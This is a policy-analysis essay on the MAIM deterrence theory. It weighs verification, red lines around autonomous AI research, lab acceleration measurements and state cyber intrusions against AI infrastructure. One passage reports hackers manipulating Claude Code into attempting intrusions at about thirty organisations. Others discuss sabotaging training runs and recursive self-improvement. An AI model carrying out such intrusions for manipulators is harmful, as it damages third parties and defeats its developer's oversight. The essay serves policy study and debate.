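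The tools for monitoring another country's AI projects were at an early stage. Hendrycks and Khoja mention chips that can report their location and AI-assisted inspections of data centers, and describe research on both as "early yet promising". Fist told Congress that security features already in AI chips can help show whether somebody has smuggled a chip after export, but that physical tampering can defeat them and that an attacker can read secrets from a chip's electromagnetic emissions. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends satellite images as one of several ways to monitor a future agreement.

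Washington also gained a new source of information through trade. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, describes the conditions Washington attached when it loosened controls on a class of chips just below the frontier. The exporter must identify the Chinese buyer's downstream users, restrict resale and prevent unauthorized remote access. The institute doubts that anyone can enforce these conditions. If they work, American officials will learn who uses those chips, though not what for, and China will learn nothing in return.

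*Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026), published in August by the national security site War on the Rocks, gives the most careful treatment of a two-sided arrangement. It begins with the 1963 negotiations over a nuclear test ban. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so a complete ban needed inspections on the ground. Nikita Khrushchev offered three a year, and the United States wanted seven. Each government based its number on how much doubt it would accept and how much spying by inspectors it would tolerate, not on a technical calculation. They never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

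Daley then imagines an agreement under which the United States and China would declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computation. Laboratories and cloud companies would keep tamper-evident records of how they used their chips. A joint secretariat would compare these records with chip inventories and could ask for access to a site if they didn't match. The agreement would let both sides keep developing AI but would prevent them from surprising each other.

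He mainly argues that solving one verification problem can make another worse. Drawing on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, he says that inspectors who see enough to confirm a rival's compliance also see things that would help in a later conflict. Restricting what inspectors see protects those secrets but leaves doubt about compliance. Better AI analysis helps inspectors detect violations but also lets them deduce more from the access they have. Domestic opponents can then use any remaining doubt to demand more intrusive checks.

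More than a third of the computing power in ChinaTalk's estimate for China comes from chips outside the country, many of them in Southeast Asia. An agreement that covered only the two countries' own territory would miss these chips, and Daley accepts that a real agreement would need cooperation from other countries that host chips. A threshold for training runs might also miss an intelligence recursion, which could consist of many smaller experiments.

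Daley's argument is most awkward for MAIM where it concerns motive. He thinks an exchange of warnings is plausible if neither side expects a small lead to become a lasting monopoly. If a lead might be decisive, as MAIM assumes, the side that is behind would welcome monitoring, but the leader would have no reason to agree to it. Verification would repair MAIM's premise that each side can see the other's projects, but it is therefore easiest to negotiate when neither side expects a decisive lead and so neither needs MAIM.

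Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat of sabotage supplies the missing motive. A leader that would never volunteer for inspections might accept them if the alternative were attacks on its data centers. That is possible, but the threat would have to work before verification exists, while the rival must still judge the leader's progress from cooling fans, published models and espionage.

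## Whether there was a recognisable point at which to intervene

In deterrence theory, a red line is an act that one state warns another not to commit. The warned state has to know roughly where the line is. Otherwise it may cross it by accident, and it has little reason to hold back, because it can't tell how much restraint would keep it safe. The state giving the warning needs a line too, or its officials will have to argue during a crisis about whether the rival has gone too far.

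In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) sets three conditions for a workable red line. The rival must be unable to get what it wants without crossing it, and the deterring state must be able to monitor it and explain it clearly. He illustrates deterrence with Taiwan. Washington leaves its response to a Chinese attack uncertain, but both Washington and Beijing would recognize a large-scale invasion when it began.

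### Fully autonomous research as the line

Hendrycks and colleagues give intelligence recursion, in which AI does AI research fully autonomously, as their main example of an activity worth deterring. They distinguish it from AI-assisted research, which people still direct. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI working around the clock, each doing world-class research at 100 times human speed. Even if this made AI progress only ten times faster, a decade of development would take a year.

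A commenter defending the theory under an article by two of its critics argued for drawing the line at the start of a recursion. A lead of a few months normally means a modest difference in capability, but during a recursion it could mean an enormous one. The commenter therefore saw starting a recursion, unlike ordinary development, as a bid for dominance.

The authors presented this line as unfinished. They class "define escalation thresholds" among the "wicked problems" of AI policy, meaning open-ended problems that need constant adjustment, but they class preparing cyberattacks on data centers as a tame technical problem. Hendrycks and Khoja also concede that a threat tied to a term as vague as "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) would not shape a rival's expectations.

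### The small-steps objection

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney argue that AI development has no equivalent of a nuclear launch. If the United States moves toward superintelligence gradually, China has to choose when to object, and each new step will look much like the last. Strategists call this salami slicing, which means taking what a state wants in steps too small for any one of them to justify a fight. Existing norms make the steps look even more innocent, because governments regard training AI models as legitimate business and missile strikes on data centers as outrageous.

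MIRI adds that a rival would have trouble measuring each small advance. Training a model to write better software also makes it better at AI research, whether or not the developer intends that. Developers often can't predict what a new model will be able to do, and they can extend its abilities after the main training run with further training and software tools, so a model that inspectors find harmless may not be harmless a few months later.

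OpenAI's plans show how small the last step before a recursion could be. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), the company wants to build, by March 2028, an automated AI researcher that would work under human supervision. Under MAIM's definition, research that people supervise is not a recursion. OpenAI could therefore fully reach its goal without starting a recursion, and might then start one simply by no longer requiring a person to approve each project, a change that satellites could not detect.

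A ban on one method can also push work into another. In August 2026 OpenAI restricted its Astra model to more secure research environments because of preliminary evidence of critical cyber capabilities. The following week, the chips it assigned to Astra-class models in one type of training fell by a further 59%, but work on other models rose enough to offset about 85% of the decline. If a rival government forbade recursion, developers might similarly shift to research that is almost autonomous. Hendrycks and Khoja would count this as a partial success, since they want threats to steer developers away from the riskiest methods, but it would be a success only if the substitute were much slower or safer.

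Proponents of mutual assured AI malfunction argue that norms change. Mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930, and they expect governments to take a harsher view of building superintelligence as they come to understand it. They may well be right, but this is a prediction about a later period and does not identify a point at which to intervene in 2025 or 2026.

### The speed objection

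Abecassis raises a second problem in his essay for MIRI. Some people find it plausible that a recursion would run too quickly for a rival to identify it and respond. Even if it took longer, a government that waited until AI systems capable of recursion were in use would be reacting at the last possible moment, with almost no margin for error.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that, in most projections, getting from recursion to superintelligence takes months to years, which would leave plenty of time for sabotage. They add that if the line proved too close to superintelligence, inspections and other transparency measures could help states commit to earlier lines.

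Having months to intervene may be less reassuring than it sounds. Suppose a rival starts six months behind, the leader begins a recursion that makes its progress ten times faster, and the rival takes two months to notice, about as long as Washington took to react to DeepSeek's reasoning model. In those two months the leader makes 20 months of ordinary progress and the rival makes two, so the gap grows from six months to two years before anyone has chosen a target. Sabotage could still stop the project at that point, but the leader would have much better tools for defending itself.

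Forecasts from late 2026 fall toward the short end of "months to years". Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writes that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes a projection by the writer Benjamin Todd that Anthropic's model Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and that automation will plausibly be near complete by the end of that year. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, or AI building better AI.) Both extrapolate from short trends, so they are weak evidence about the date, but they suggest that a rival would have many months of warning before a recursion began, even if it had little time afterwards.

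### What the companies reported

A rival tracking progress towards recursion had much better public information in late 2026 than a year earlier. In September, Anthropic published three sets of measurements: how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well it oversees its AI agents, and how it allocates computing power. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives better visibility for governments as one reason for publishing them.

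Anthropic reported that Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report on a Chinese technology site, describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 research tasks from July's work records, internal messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude investigated how people and AI shared each kind of task. A separate Claude model then graded the result on a scale devised by Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 for no AI involvement to AL5 for full autonomy. At AL4, AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction and people only supervise.

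None of the work reached AL5, the level that corresponds to recursion. The 26% figure depends on how Anthropic divides its research into tasks and on one Claude model's judgment of another's work, so a rival could reasonably wonder whether the true figure was 15% or 40%. The change over six months is harder to dismiss. By August, over 90% of the work was at least a collaboration between people and AI, so AI-assisted research, which Hendrycks and colleagues contrast with recursion, had become nearly universal at the company.

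OpenAI measured something different. The November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), subtitled "The jagged frontier", covers tasks that researchers gave to its coding agents (AI systems that write and run software). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main results:

| Type of task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
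| Would take a person two to four hours | 23% completed without help | 46% |
| Would take a person four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

The 46% is a success rate on delegated tasks, so it does not mean that AI did 46% of OpenAI's research. Researchers presumably delegate what they think an agent can handle. The success rate ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

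Research projects consist of many tasks in sequence, so errors accumulate. If a project needed ten tasks, each with a 46% chance of success, an agent that could not detect its failures and retry would finish about one project in 2,400. Real agents can often retry, so this exaggerates the difficulty, but it shows why an agent that succeeds about half the time is far from autonomous. Agents also fall short in choosing what to work on. OpenAI wrote in September that people still set its research priorities and decide which results to pursue, and that high-level planning made up a minimal share of what its agents produced. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the company still called humans "central to AI development" in November.

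A third measure is the time horizon from METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models. According to *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, researchers calculate it by timing human experts on a range of tasks, estimating how a model's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer, and finding the task length at which that chance is 50%.

*metr time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, found early in 2026 that METR's time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, or doubling every 3.6 months. Before 2024 they had grown about threefold a year. The post forecast that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027. If it did not, a horizon of one working day would become ten working days a year later. Even then, somebody else would have chosen and specified the task, and a 50% success rate would mean that somebody had to check the result. The trend also supports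 Wildeford and Delaney, because even the change from threefold to tenfold growth appeared only as a steeper curve, with no single event that a rival could identify as the crossing of a threshold.

### A written threshold that insiders disputed

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules for managing dangerous capabilities, defines a threshold of "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra summarizes its two conditions. Overall progress in capabilities must be, or be about to become, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. The acceleration must also plausibly be due to AI automating research rather than to more computing power or other inputs.

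This rule is one a company set for itself, not a warning from one state to another. It is still a useful test of whether anybody can tell when a project has crossed such a line, because METR had access that no foreign government could expect. METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They did the work of about two and a half full-time people, reviewing internal data and conducting about fifteen interviews.

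METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Measured by Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, improvement was 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and adding models from other companies lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

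The threshold was a doubling, and these ranges extend well above and below it. Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version, concluded that the company had already crossed it. A separate METR document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its models as of mid-July were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already passed an early warning threshold.

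A foreign intelligence service would have found the acceleration harder to detect than METR did. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could still argue that progress had not accelerated, apart from one jump. The acceleration became clear only with scores from unreleased models. Without METR's announcement, a government that relied on public releases could therefore have missed it altogether.

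The dispute doesn't refute MAIM's proposed line. Globaia summarizes METR's finding that the speedup came mainly from AI helping researchers. AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training, although researchers described "signs of life". METR and Anthropic could disagree about a doubling and still agree that recursion had not begun. A line based on autonomy may be easier to recognize from inside a company than one based on speed.

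A line based on autonomy might come too late, however. Cotra estimates how much more productive AI must already have made researchers if better algorithms alone have doubled the overall rate at which capabilities improve. More computing power for training also improves capabilities, so algorithmic progress must have sped up by more than a factor of two, and she uses a range of two to three. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In a simple model where labor and experimental computing power matter equally, algorithmic progress grows with the square root of labor, so AI must have made labor four to nine times (2² to 3²) as productive. She raises this to about ten because new ideas become harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally reported a figure of about twelve.

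All of that would count as assisted research, and so fall on the permitted side of the line. It is still far from the tenfold overall speedup that Hendrycks and colleagues imagine. In Cotra's simple model, making algorithmic progress ten times faster would require labor to become a hundred times as productive if computing power for experiments grew no faster. But a rival fears a recursion mainly because of its speed, and assisted research can provide some of that speed while humans are still involved.

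### Whether an ambiguous line is enough

Hendrycks and Khoja support their claim that ambiguous threats can deter with examples from defense and law. American generals have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear force. They have not specified how destructive, and no rival has tested the threshold by taking down the American power grid. Laws also constrain people even though they often depend on imprecise words like "reasonable".

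The comparison with the power grid is imperfect. Both sides would notice a blackout, so the only uncertainty is how severe it has to be to cross the line. With AI research, they may disagree about whether anything has happened. Courts turn the legal term "reasonable" into usable rules case by case. States would instead have to rely on continuing talks, as Hendrycks and Khoja recommend, and talks can refine a vague line only if a government has first said that it has one.

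The same example also reveals a problem for the saboteur. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open the possibility of nuclear retaliation for a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. If that ambiguity deters China from attacking the power grid, it may also deter attacks on American data centers.

Hendrycks and Khoja suggest, as a last resort, that early sabotage could show a rival where the red line is. This conflicts with an advantage that Hendrycks and colleagues see in cyberattacks, which is that training runs are unpredictable even without sabotage, so the attacker has cover and the diplomatic repercussions are limited. But a developer that mistakes sabotage for a software bug learns nothing about a red line. To communicate one, the attacker has to let the victim know, at least privately, who did it and why, and so loses much of that cover.

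MIRI proposes to move the line much earlier, to the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centers. That would be easier to monitor, but it would forestall advanced AI altogether and delay its benefits. The possible lines present a rival with an awkward choice:

| Possible line | How a rival could check it | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A very large concentration of AI chips | Satellite images, permits, trade records | Several American companies had one |
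| AI leads a set share of a company's research | Company disclosures or espionage | About 26% at Anthropic, by its own estimate |
| AI doubles the pace of progress | Inside access, including to unreleased models | Anthropic was close to it or past it |
| Research is fully autonomous | Probably espionage | Anthropic found none in its own work |

Lines closer to the danger are harder to observe. But if a government chose the most visible line, it would have to threaten sabotage over data centers that already existed and mostly served ordinary customers, which MAIM's proponents want to avoid. They hope that the threat of sabotage would get states the inspections they need to tell dangerous projects from harmless ones. MIRI objects that this is circular, because a state can't make a credible threat about a line until it can monitor that line. Good enough secret intelligence could let a state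 monitor the line without inspections, but METR's experience suggests that even very good access might not settle whether the line had been crossed.

### What a lack of reaction would imply

These disclosures were easy for any government to find. IT之家 reported Anthropic's 26% figure in Chinese the day Anthropic published it. Scripps News ran an Associated Press story on METR's assessment, *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), the day the assessment came out. Press coverage doesn't show whether any government reacted, and a government could deliver a warning in private.

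In April 2025 MIRI asked why no one had yet seen threats or sabotage, beyond export controls, aimed at stopping AI progress. If by late 2026 Beijing had still neither named a point at which it would intervene nor responded to the American figures, the significance of that would depend on the version of the theory.

If the line is drawn at fully autonomous research, the theory predicts no response yet. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes an AI that autonomously designs its own successor and adds, "We are not there yet." An absence of warnings from other states would still count somewhat against the March 2025 claim that deterrence was already in force, because OpenAI had published a target date for its automated researcher, and a state that hoped to deter the next step would do better to give its warning before that date.

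Silence from rivals would count more heavily against the version in which the line is ambiguous and pressure rises gradually. Hendrycks and Khoja recommend that states escalate their interventions to communicate "rising discomfort". Claude's share of Anthropic's research went from almost nothing to about a quarter in six months, and METR found that progress had roughly doubled. If rivals felt such discomfort, this was a natural time to show it, with a diplomatic complaint, a demand for inspections or a limited attack that the victim could recognize as a warning.

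If Wildeford and Delaney's objection is right, rivals would stay silent at 26% and at every later step. Under the strict version of MAIM, they would stay silent only until research becomes fully autonomous, so evidence from 2026 cannot distinguish the two views. Evidence could distinguish them if a company came close to removing people from its research, which on Todd's extrapolation could happen by the end of 2027. If a rival knew the company was that close and still did nothing, that would be strong evidence for the critics, whereas a specific warning beforehand would be the best evidence yet that there was a recognisable point at which to intervene.

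## What state-linked cyber intrusions showed

A rival that said nothing while American AI research sped up could still have acted in secret, most likely by hacking. Between 2024 and 2026 the United States and China each accused the other, sometimes in great detail, of breaking into important networks. Most of these accusations concern spying, and a few concern preparations for wartime disruption. None of the public accusations shows a state damaging a frontier AI project.

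### Espionage, pre-positioning and sabotage

Espionage means copying information. A spy usually wants the target to keep working, because a broken system yields no more secrets and prompts an investigation. Pre-positioning means gaining hidden access in peacetime and keeping it, so that the intruder can disrupt the system later. Sabotage means actually disrupting the system.

Espionage, pre-positioning for later sabotage, and sabotage itself all start with an intruder inside a network, but hackers who can read a company's email can't necessarily stop its machines. For sabotage, they would also need access to the systems that control the machines and enough knowledge of the equipment to cause damage that operators can't quickly undo. Their government would then have to decide that the damage was worth the consequences. Governments tolerate spying much more readily than destruction, since nearly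 all of them spy. Evidence of espionage is therefore weak evidence of pre-positioning, and even well-documented pre-positioning doesn't show that a government would use its access.

Investigators distinguish espionage from preparation for sabotage mainly by the target and the intruder's behavior. A water utility holds few secrets worth stealing, so espionage is a poor explanation when hackers stay in its network for years, copy little, and look for a route to the pumps.

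### Volt Typhoon

The best-documented case of pre-positioning is Volt Typhoon, Microsoft's name for a Chinese state-sponsored hacking group. *Major Cyber Incident* (Bamber and Shelley, 2026) dates the group's intrusions from mid-2021. It got into communications, utility, transportation, maritime and government organizations, among others, in Guam and on the American mainland. Microsoft and the Five Eyes (the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) exposed the group on May 24, 2023. Microsoft then had only medium confidence that the group was preparing to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia in a future crisis.

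American agencies had become more certain by February 2024, when the FBI, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) said they had high confidence that the group was positioning itself to reach the systems that run physical equipment. They based this on its choice of targets and on behavior that did not fit ordinary espionage. The intruders used valid accounts and the victims' own administrative tools instead of distinctive malware. They had kept access to some networks for at least five years, so the intrusions would have begun well before 2021.

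China's foreign ministry called the 2023 report on Volt Typhoon disinformation, and Chinese agencies later claimed that the group was a criminal ransomware gang. In April 2025, however, The Wall Street Journal reported that at a secret meeting in Geneva the previous December, Chinese officials had linked the intrusions to American support for Taiwan. The American delegation took the remarks as an indirect admission and a warning.

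If the delegation was right, Volt Typhoon comes close to the kind of threat MAIM describes, but it was apparently meant to make the United States hesitate over Taiwan and did not depend on how good American AI is. *Volt Typhoon hacks likely to inspire copycats, CNMF's Mahlock says* (Demarest, 2024) described a similar concern in the American military, that attacks on food and water delivery, health care and defense contractors could hamper its response to a crisis.

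The access could still be useful against AI. Data centers need a lot of electricity, and Hendrycks and colleagues list a nearby power plant among the possible targets of an overt cyberattack. A group already hidden inside utilities might be able to stop a training run by cutting its power, without entering an AI company's network. Volt Typhoon therefore modestly supports the vulnerability premise, though nobody has publicly shown that the group could black out a particular data center, or for how long. It gives almost no support to the threat premise, because China would want this access for a war over Taiwan even if AI did not exist.

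Volt Typhoon kept operating after it lost part of its infrastructure. In January 2024 American authorities announced that they had removed the group's malware from hundreds of small routers, which it had used to hide the origin of its traffic. *China's 'Volt Typhoon' quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the hackers then built a replacement. The operation ran for three years against government, defense and infrastructure networks, and DiMolfetta's sources said it had also affected Energy Department facilities and utilities. *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon's covert, ephemeral network* (Kapko, 2026) reports that the hackers got into hundreds of infrastructure networks. They routed their traffic through hacked devices that they rapidly replaced, so blocking any one device achieved little.

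American authorities had disrupted a similar China-backed operation in August 2026. *Federal authorities disrupt China-backed hacking operation targeting US critical infrastructure* (Jones, 2026) describes a yearslong campaign against key sectors and federal agencies that also relied on compromised internet-connected devices.

These cases support the MAIM proposal's view that attackers have the advantage, at least in gaining and keeping access to networks. Ferren, Segal and Doshi reach a similar conclusion in *The Cyber Gap*, a September 2026 report for the Council on Foreign Relations. They argue that China has built its hacking forces to gain leverage in peacetime and cause havoc in a conflict, and that the United States has neither adequate defenses nor a credible deterrent. But China apparently had access for several years without disrupting anything important. The intrusions don't show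 whether something restrained Beijing or it had no reason yet to act.

### Salt Typhoon and the Claude campaign

Salt Typhoon, a separate Chinese group, spied on telephone companies. On November 13, 2024, the FBI and CISA confirmed that hackers affiliated with the Chinese government had broken into several American carriers. The hackers stole customers' call records and intercepted the private communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics. They also copied information about wiretaps that American courts had ordered. By the end of the year, the White House had counted nine affected American companies.

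In January 2025 the US Treasury sanctioned a company in Sichuan for its part in the intrusions. In August agencies from 13 countries named that company and two others as suppliers of cyber services to China's military and intelligence agencies. Much of the technical evidence is public, but most of the evidence linking the hackers to the Chinese state is classified. The Chinese government denied responsibility and accused the United States of spreading false information.

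Salt Typhoon is mainly relevant to MAIM's visibility premise. An intelligence service that can read officials' messages and see whom they call might learn what the US government knows about American AI, or which executives are briefing it. No public evidence shows that the hackers used their access this way, and their known targets suggest ordinary political espionage.

Hackers used AI much more directly in an operation that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025 and disclosed that November. They manipulated Claude Code, the company's programming agent, into attempting intrusions at about thirty organizations around the world, and succeeded in a small number of cases. The targets included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic said with high confidence that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible. The company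 relied largely on its own records of how the hackers used Claude, and published little that outsiders could use to check the attribution. China's embassy in Washington denied involvement.

The hackers used Claude as a tool, and there is no sign that they were trying to damage it. Anthropic did not name the targets, so the technology companies among them could have included an AI developer, but even then the aim would most likely have been spying. The operation is more informative about how much labor intrusions require. If AI agents can do much of the work, a state can attempt more intrusions with the same staff. However, relying on an American company's model allowed that company to watch the hackers.

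Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers further operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. According to Constantin's *Anthropic's Claude misuse report* (2026), some had ties to China, Russia, Iran and Yemen. They ranged from spying and weapons software to distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a rival's. Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable or new, so they don't indicate how common state hacking with Claude was.

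### China's accusations against the NSA

China accused the United States of similar conduct. On April 15, 2025, police in Harbin offered rewards for information about three people they identified as NSA employees. The police said the agency had attacked the systems of the Asian Winter Games, which the city had hosted in February, including a registration system that held athletes' personal data. They also accused it of targeting energy, transportation, water, telecommunications and defense research organizations in the surrounding province. A Chinese government cybersecurity center had earlier counted more than 270,000 foreign attacks on the Games' systems and traced most of them to American internet addresses.

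On October 19, 2025, China's Ministry of State Security made a more serious accusation. It said the NSA had broken into the National Time Service Center in Xi'an, which maintains and broadcasts the country's standard time. Banks, power grids and telephone networks depend on accurate time, so an attacker who corrupted it might disrupt all of them. According to the ministry, the NSA began in March 2022 by exploiting a flaw in a foreign phone brand's messaging service to steal data from the center's staff, and in 2023 it used stolen passwords to enter the center's computers. Between August 2023 and June 2024, it allegedly used 42 hacking tools and tried to reach a high-precision timing system so that it could paralyze the system later.

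The United States confirmed neither accusation. After the October announcement, the American embassy in Beijing did not address the claim directly and called China the most active and persistent cyber threat to American networks.

The accusations against the NSA come only from Chinese agencies, whereas several governments and private companies investigated Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon, so outsiders have less evidence for judging the Chinese claims. The claims call for caution but are plausible, since documents leaked by Edward Snowden showed that the NSA had once broken into the servers of Huawei, now China's leading designer of AI chips. If the ministry's account is accurate, the operation against the time center was the American counterpart of Volt Typhoon, in that it sought hidden access to infrastructure, which would be useful in any war and has no particular connection to AI.

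### The attacks on DeepSeek's service

On January 27, 2025, a week after releasing R1, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek temporarily limited new registrations and blamed "large-scale malicious attacks". The incident initially looks like a better candidate for MAIM because it came just after a Chinese developer had surprised Washington.

XLab, a research group at the Chinese security company QiAnXin, had observed waves of attacks since early January. Most were denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website with so much traffic that real users can't get through. On January 30, the attacks were joined by HailBot and RapperBot, two botnets, which are large groups of hijacked devices under one person's control. Chinese media emphasized that many of the attacking addresses were American.

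An internet address shows where a machine is, but not who controls it, and attackers routinely use machines in other countries. The operators of the two botnets also sold attacks to customers, which makes a government less likely to be responsible. In August 2025 American prosecutors charged a 22-year-old Oregon man with running RapperBot as a business. A state could have hired such a service to hide its role, but nobody has publicly shown that a state was behind the attacks.

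The attacks on DeepSeek would also have been a poor way to stop an AI project. A flood of traffic keeps customers out of a chatbot but does not change the model or the code that trained it. DeepSeek had already published R1's weights, so anyone could run a copy elsewhere. At most, the company lost some new users to the attacks during a week of intense publicity.

### The FBI's warnings in late 2026

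AI-assisted hacking increased sharply in the fall of 2026, and the FBI issued two notices about it. The earlier one, reprinted by the Kansas news site Hays Post as *FBI warning* (2026), describes ARTEX, a free tool that uses a language model to automate most stages of a break-in. Since at least August, attackers had used it against many industries, including technology, energy and semiconductors. Some went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. By early November, researchers had found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet.

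These industries supply much of what an AI project depends on, but the examples in the notice look like crime. In one example, financially motivated attackers stole the personal information of about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. The FBI attributed the campaigns to "a variety of malicious cyber actors".

The second notice, the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), came out on December 5. It describes campaigns since at least October against critical infrastructure worldwide, including government and law enforcement. It names no state, and *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) noted that the bureau did not identify any group or person as responsible and announced no arrests. The notice's title is misleading for readers of the MAIM debate because the Trump administration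 had ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The notice is about AI tools already in wide use.

The notice lists about a hundred internet addresses that attackers had used. The FBI advises organizations to check an address before blocking it, because cloud companies reassign addresses, and one that an attacker used in October may belong to an innocent customer by December. The same caution applies to the American addresses in the DeepSeek and Harbin cases.

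*Dark models* (Lee, 2026) argues that AI is making Chinese cyberattacks harder to detect and punish. Tools like ARTEX make this plausible, because a spy who uses the same free software as thousands of criminals leaves less distinctive evidence. But some attackers carelessly left the word "artex" in their traffic, and the rapid bursts of requests typical of AI agents are also a sign of an attack. If Lee is right, covert sabotage becomes safer for the attacker but less useful as a warning.

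### Attacks on AI developers themselves

As of December 5, 2026, there is no publicly confirmed case of a state using hacking to damage or disrupt an AI developer's training runs, models or data centers. This is true for both American and Chinese developers.

There is public evidence of attempted spying. In May 2024 the security company Proofpoint described a phishing campaign against fewer than ten people, all apparently connected to one leading American AI organization. Proofpoint suggested that the hackers wanted nonpublic information about generative AI. It also noted that the campaign came soon after reports that the US government might restrict Chinese access to American models. That October OpenAI said a suspected China-based group had sent its employees emails carrying malware, and that its defenses had stopped them. These attempts were much more clearly linked to AI than the infrastructure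 cases were, but their purpose was apparently to copy information.

People who work on AI security believe such attempts are common. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 experts and officials, who consistently reported that states were actively targeting American AI. The paper discloses that several of its writers work for companies that sell AI security services, so they have some interest in portraying the threat as large. But American intelligence agencies also identified AI as a priority for foreign spies in their 2024 threat assessment.

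Other break-ins at AI companies had no known connection to a state. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took private information about its technology. In September 2026 participants in a bug-hunting program used Claude to break into ChatGPT, according to *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (Rao, 2026). If people without a government's resources could do this, a capable intelligence service could presumably do more.

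### How well developers were protected

The usual measure of how well a developer protects its model weights is a five-level scale that researchers at the RAND Corporation published in 2024. Each level is defined by the kind of attacker that the developer could keep from stealing the weights. A company at level 3 can stop cybercrime syndicates and most disloyal employees. At level 4 it can stop the routine operations of leading intelligence services, and at level 5 it can stop their top-priority operations.

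Anthropic acknowledged the gap in May 2025, when it introduced stronger protections with its Claude Opus 4 model. It said these protections were not meant to stop the most sophisticated attackers, such as state programs that target the company specifically with novel methods or recruited insiders.

The companies' security had changed little by the end of 2026, even though their models had become much more capable. Security assessments placed both OpenAI and Anthropic at or below level 3, according to a December Financial Times report relayed by Mehta (2026) in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*. Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied their security, said neither was fully at that level. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, attributes the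 rating to two people familiar with the matter. Anonymous sources are weak support by themselves, but other evidence agrees with them. The commentary *Closing the AI Security Gap* also puts frontier developers at roughly level 3, and Anthropic conceded in its August 2026 risk report that its defenses were insufficient against state hackers using advanced techniques.

This supports the vulnerability premise, although the RAND scale is mainly about theft. An intruder who can copy a model's weights can often alter them too, but sabotage also has to cause lasting harm, ideally without anyone noticing.

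Better protection would slow AI development. Rosen said it would require cutting systems off from outside networks, controlling suppliers more strictly and giving fewer employees access to sensitive material. Hendrycks and Khoja expect the fear of sabotage to lead to restrictions like these, but by late 2026 the leading American companies had accepted only some of them. This suggests they were less worried about a hostile state than about falling behind competitors.

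Gekker and colleagues point out that private companies own the most valuable AI systems, and that the US government has not clearly committed to defending them or punishing an attacker. An adversary might reasonably conclude that the risk of stealing or sabotaging these systems is acceptable. Gekker and colleagues list a national strategy for deterring theft and sabotage among their most important priorities. They add that American agencies can usually identify who carried out a major cyberattack, but have more trouble proving it in public.

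Such a strategy would work against MAIM, because American developers would have less reason to fear sabotage. Gekker and colleagues also warn against announcing a strategy too publicly, since declaring AI systems strategic assets could draw attention to both their value and their weakness.

### How much delay sabotage buys

Stuxnet is the best historical measure of what covert cyber sabotage can achieve. Press reports attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither has officially confirmed a role. It changed the speed of Iran's uranium centrifuges until they broke, while showing the operators normal readings.

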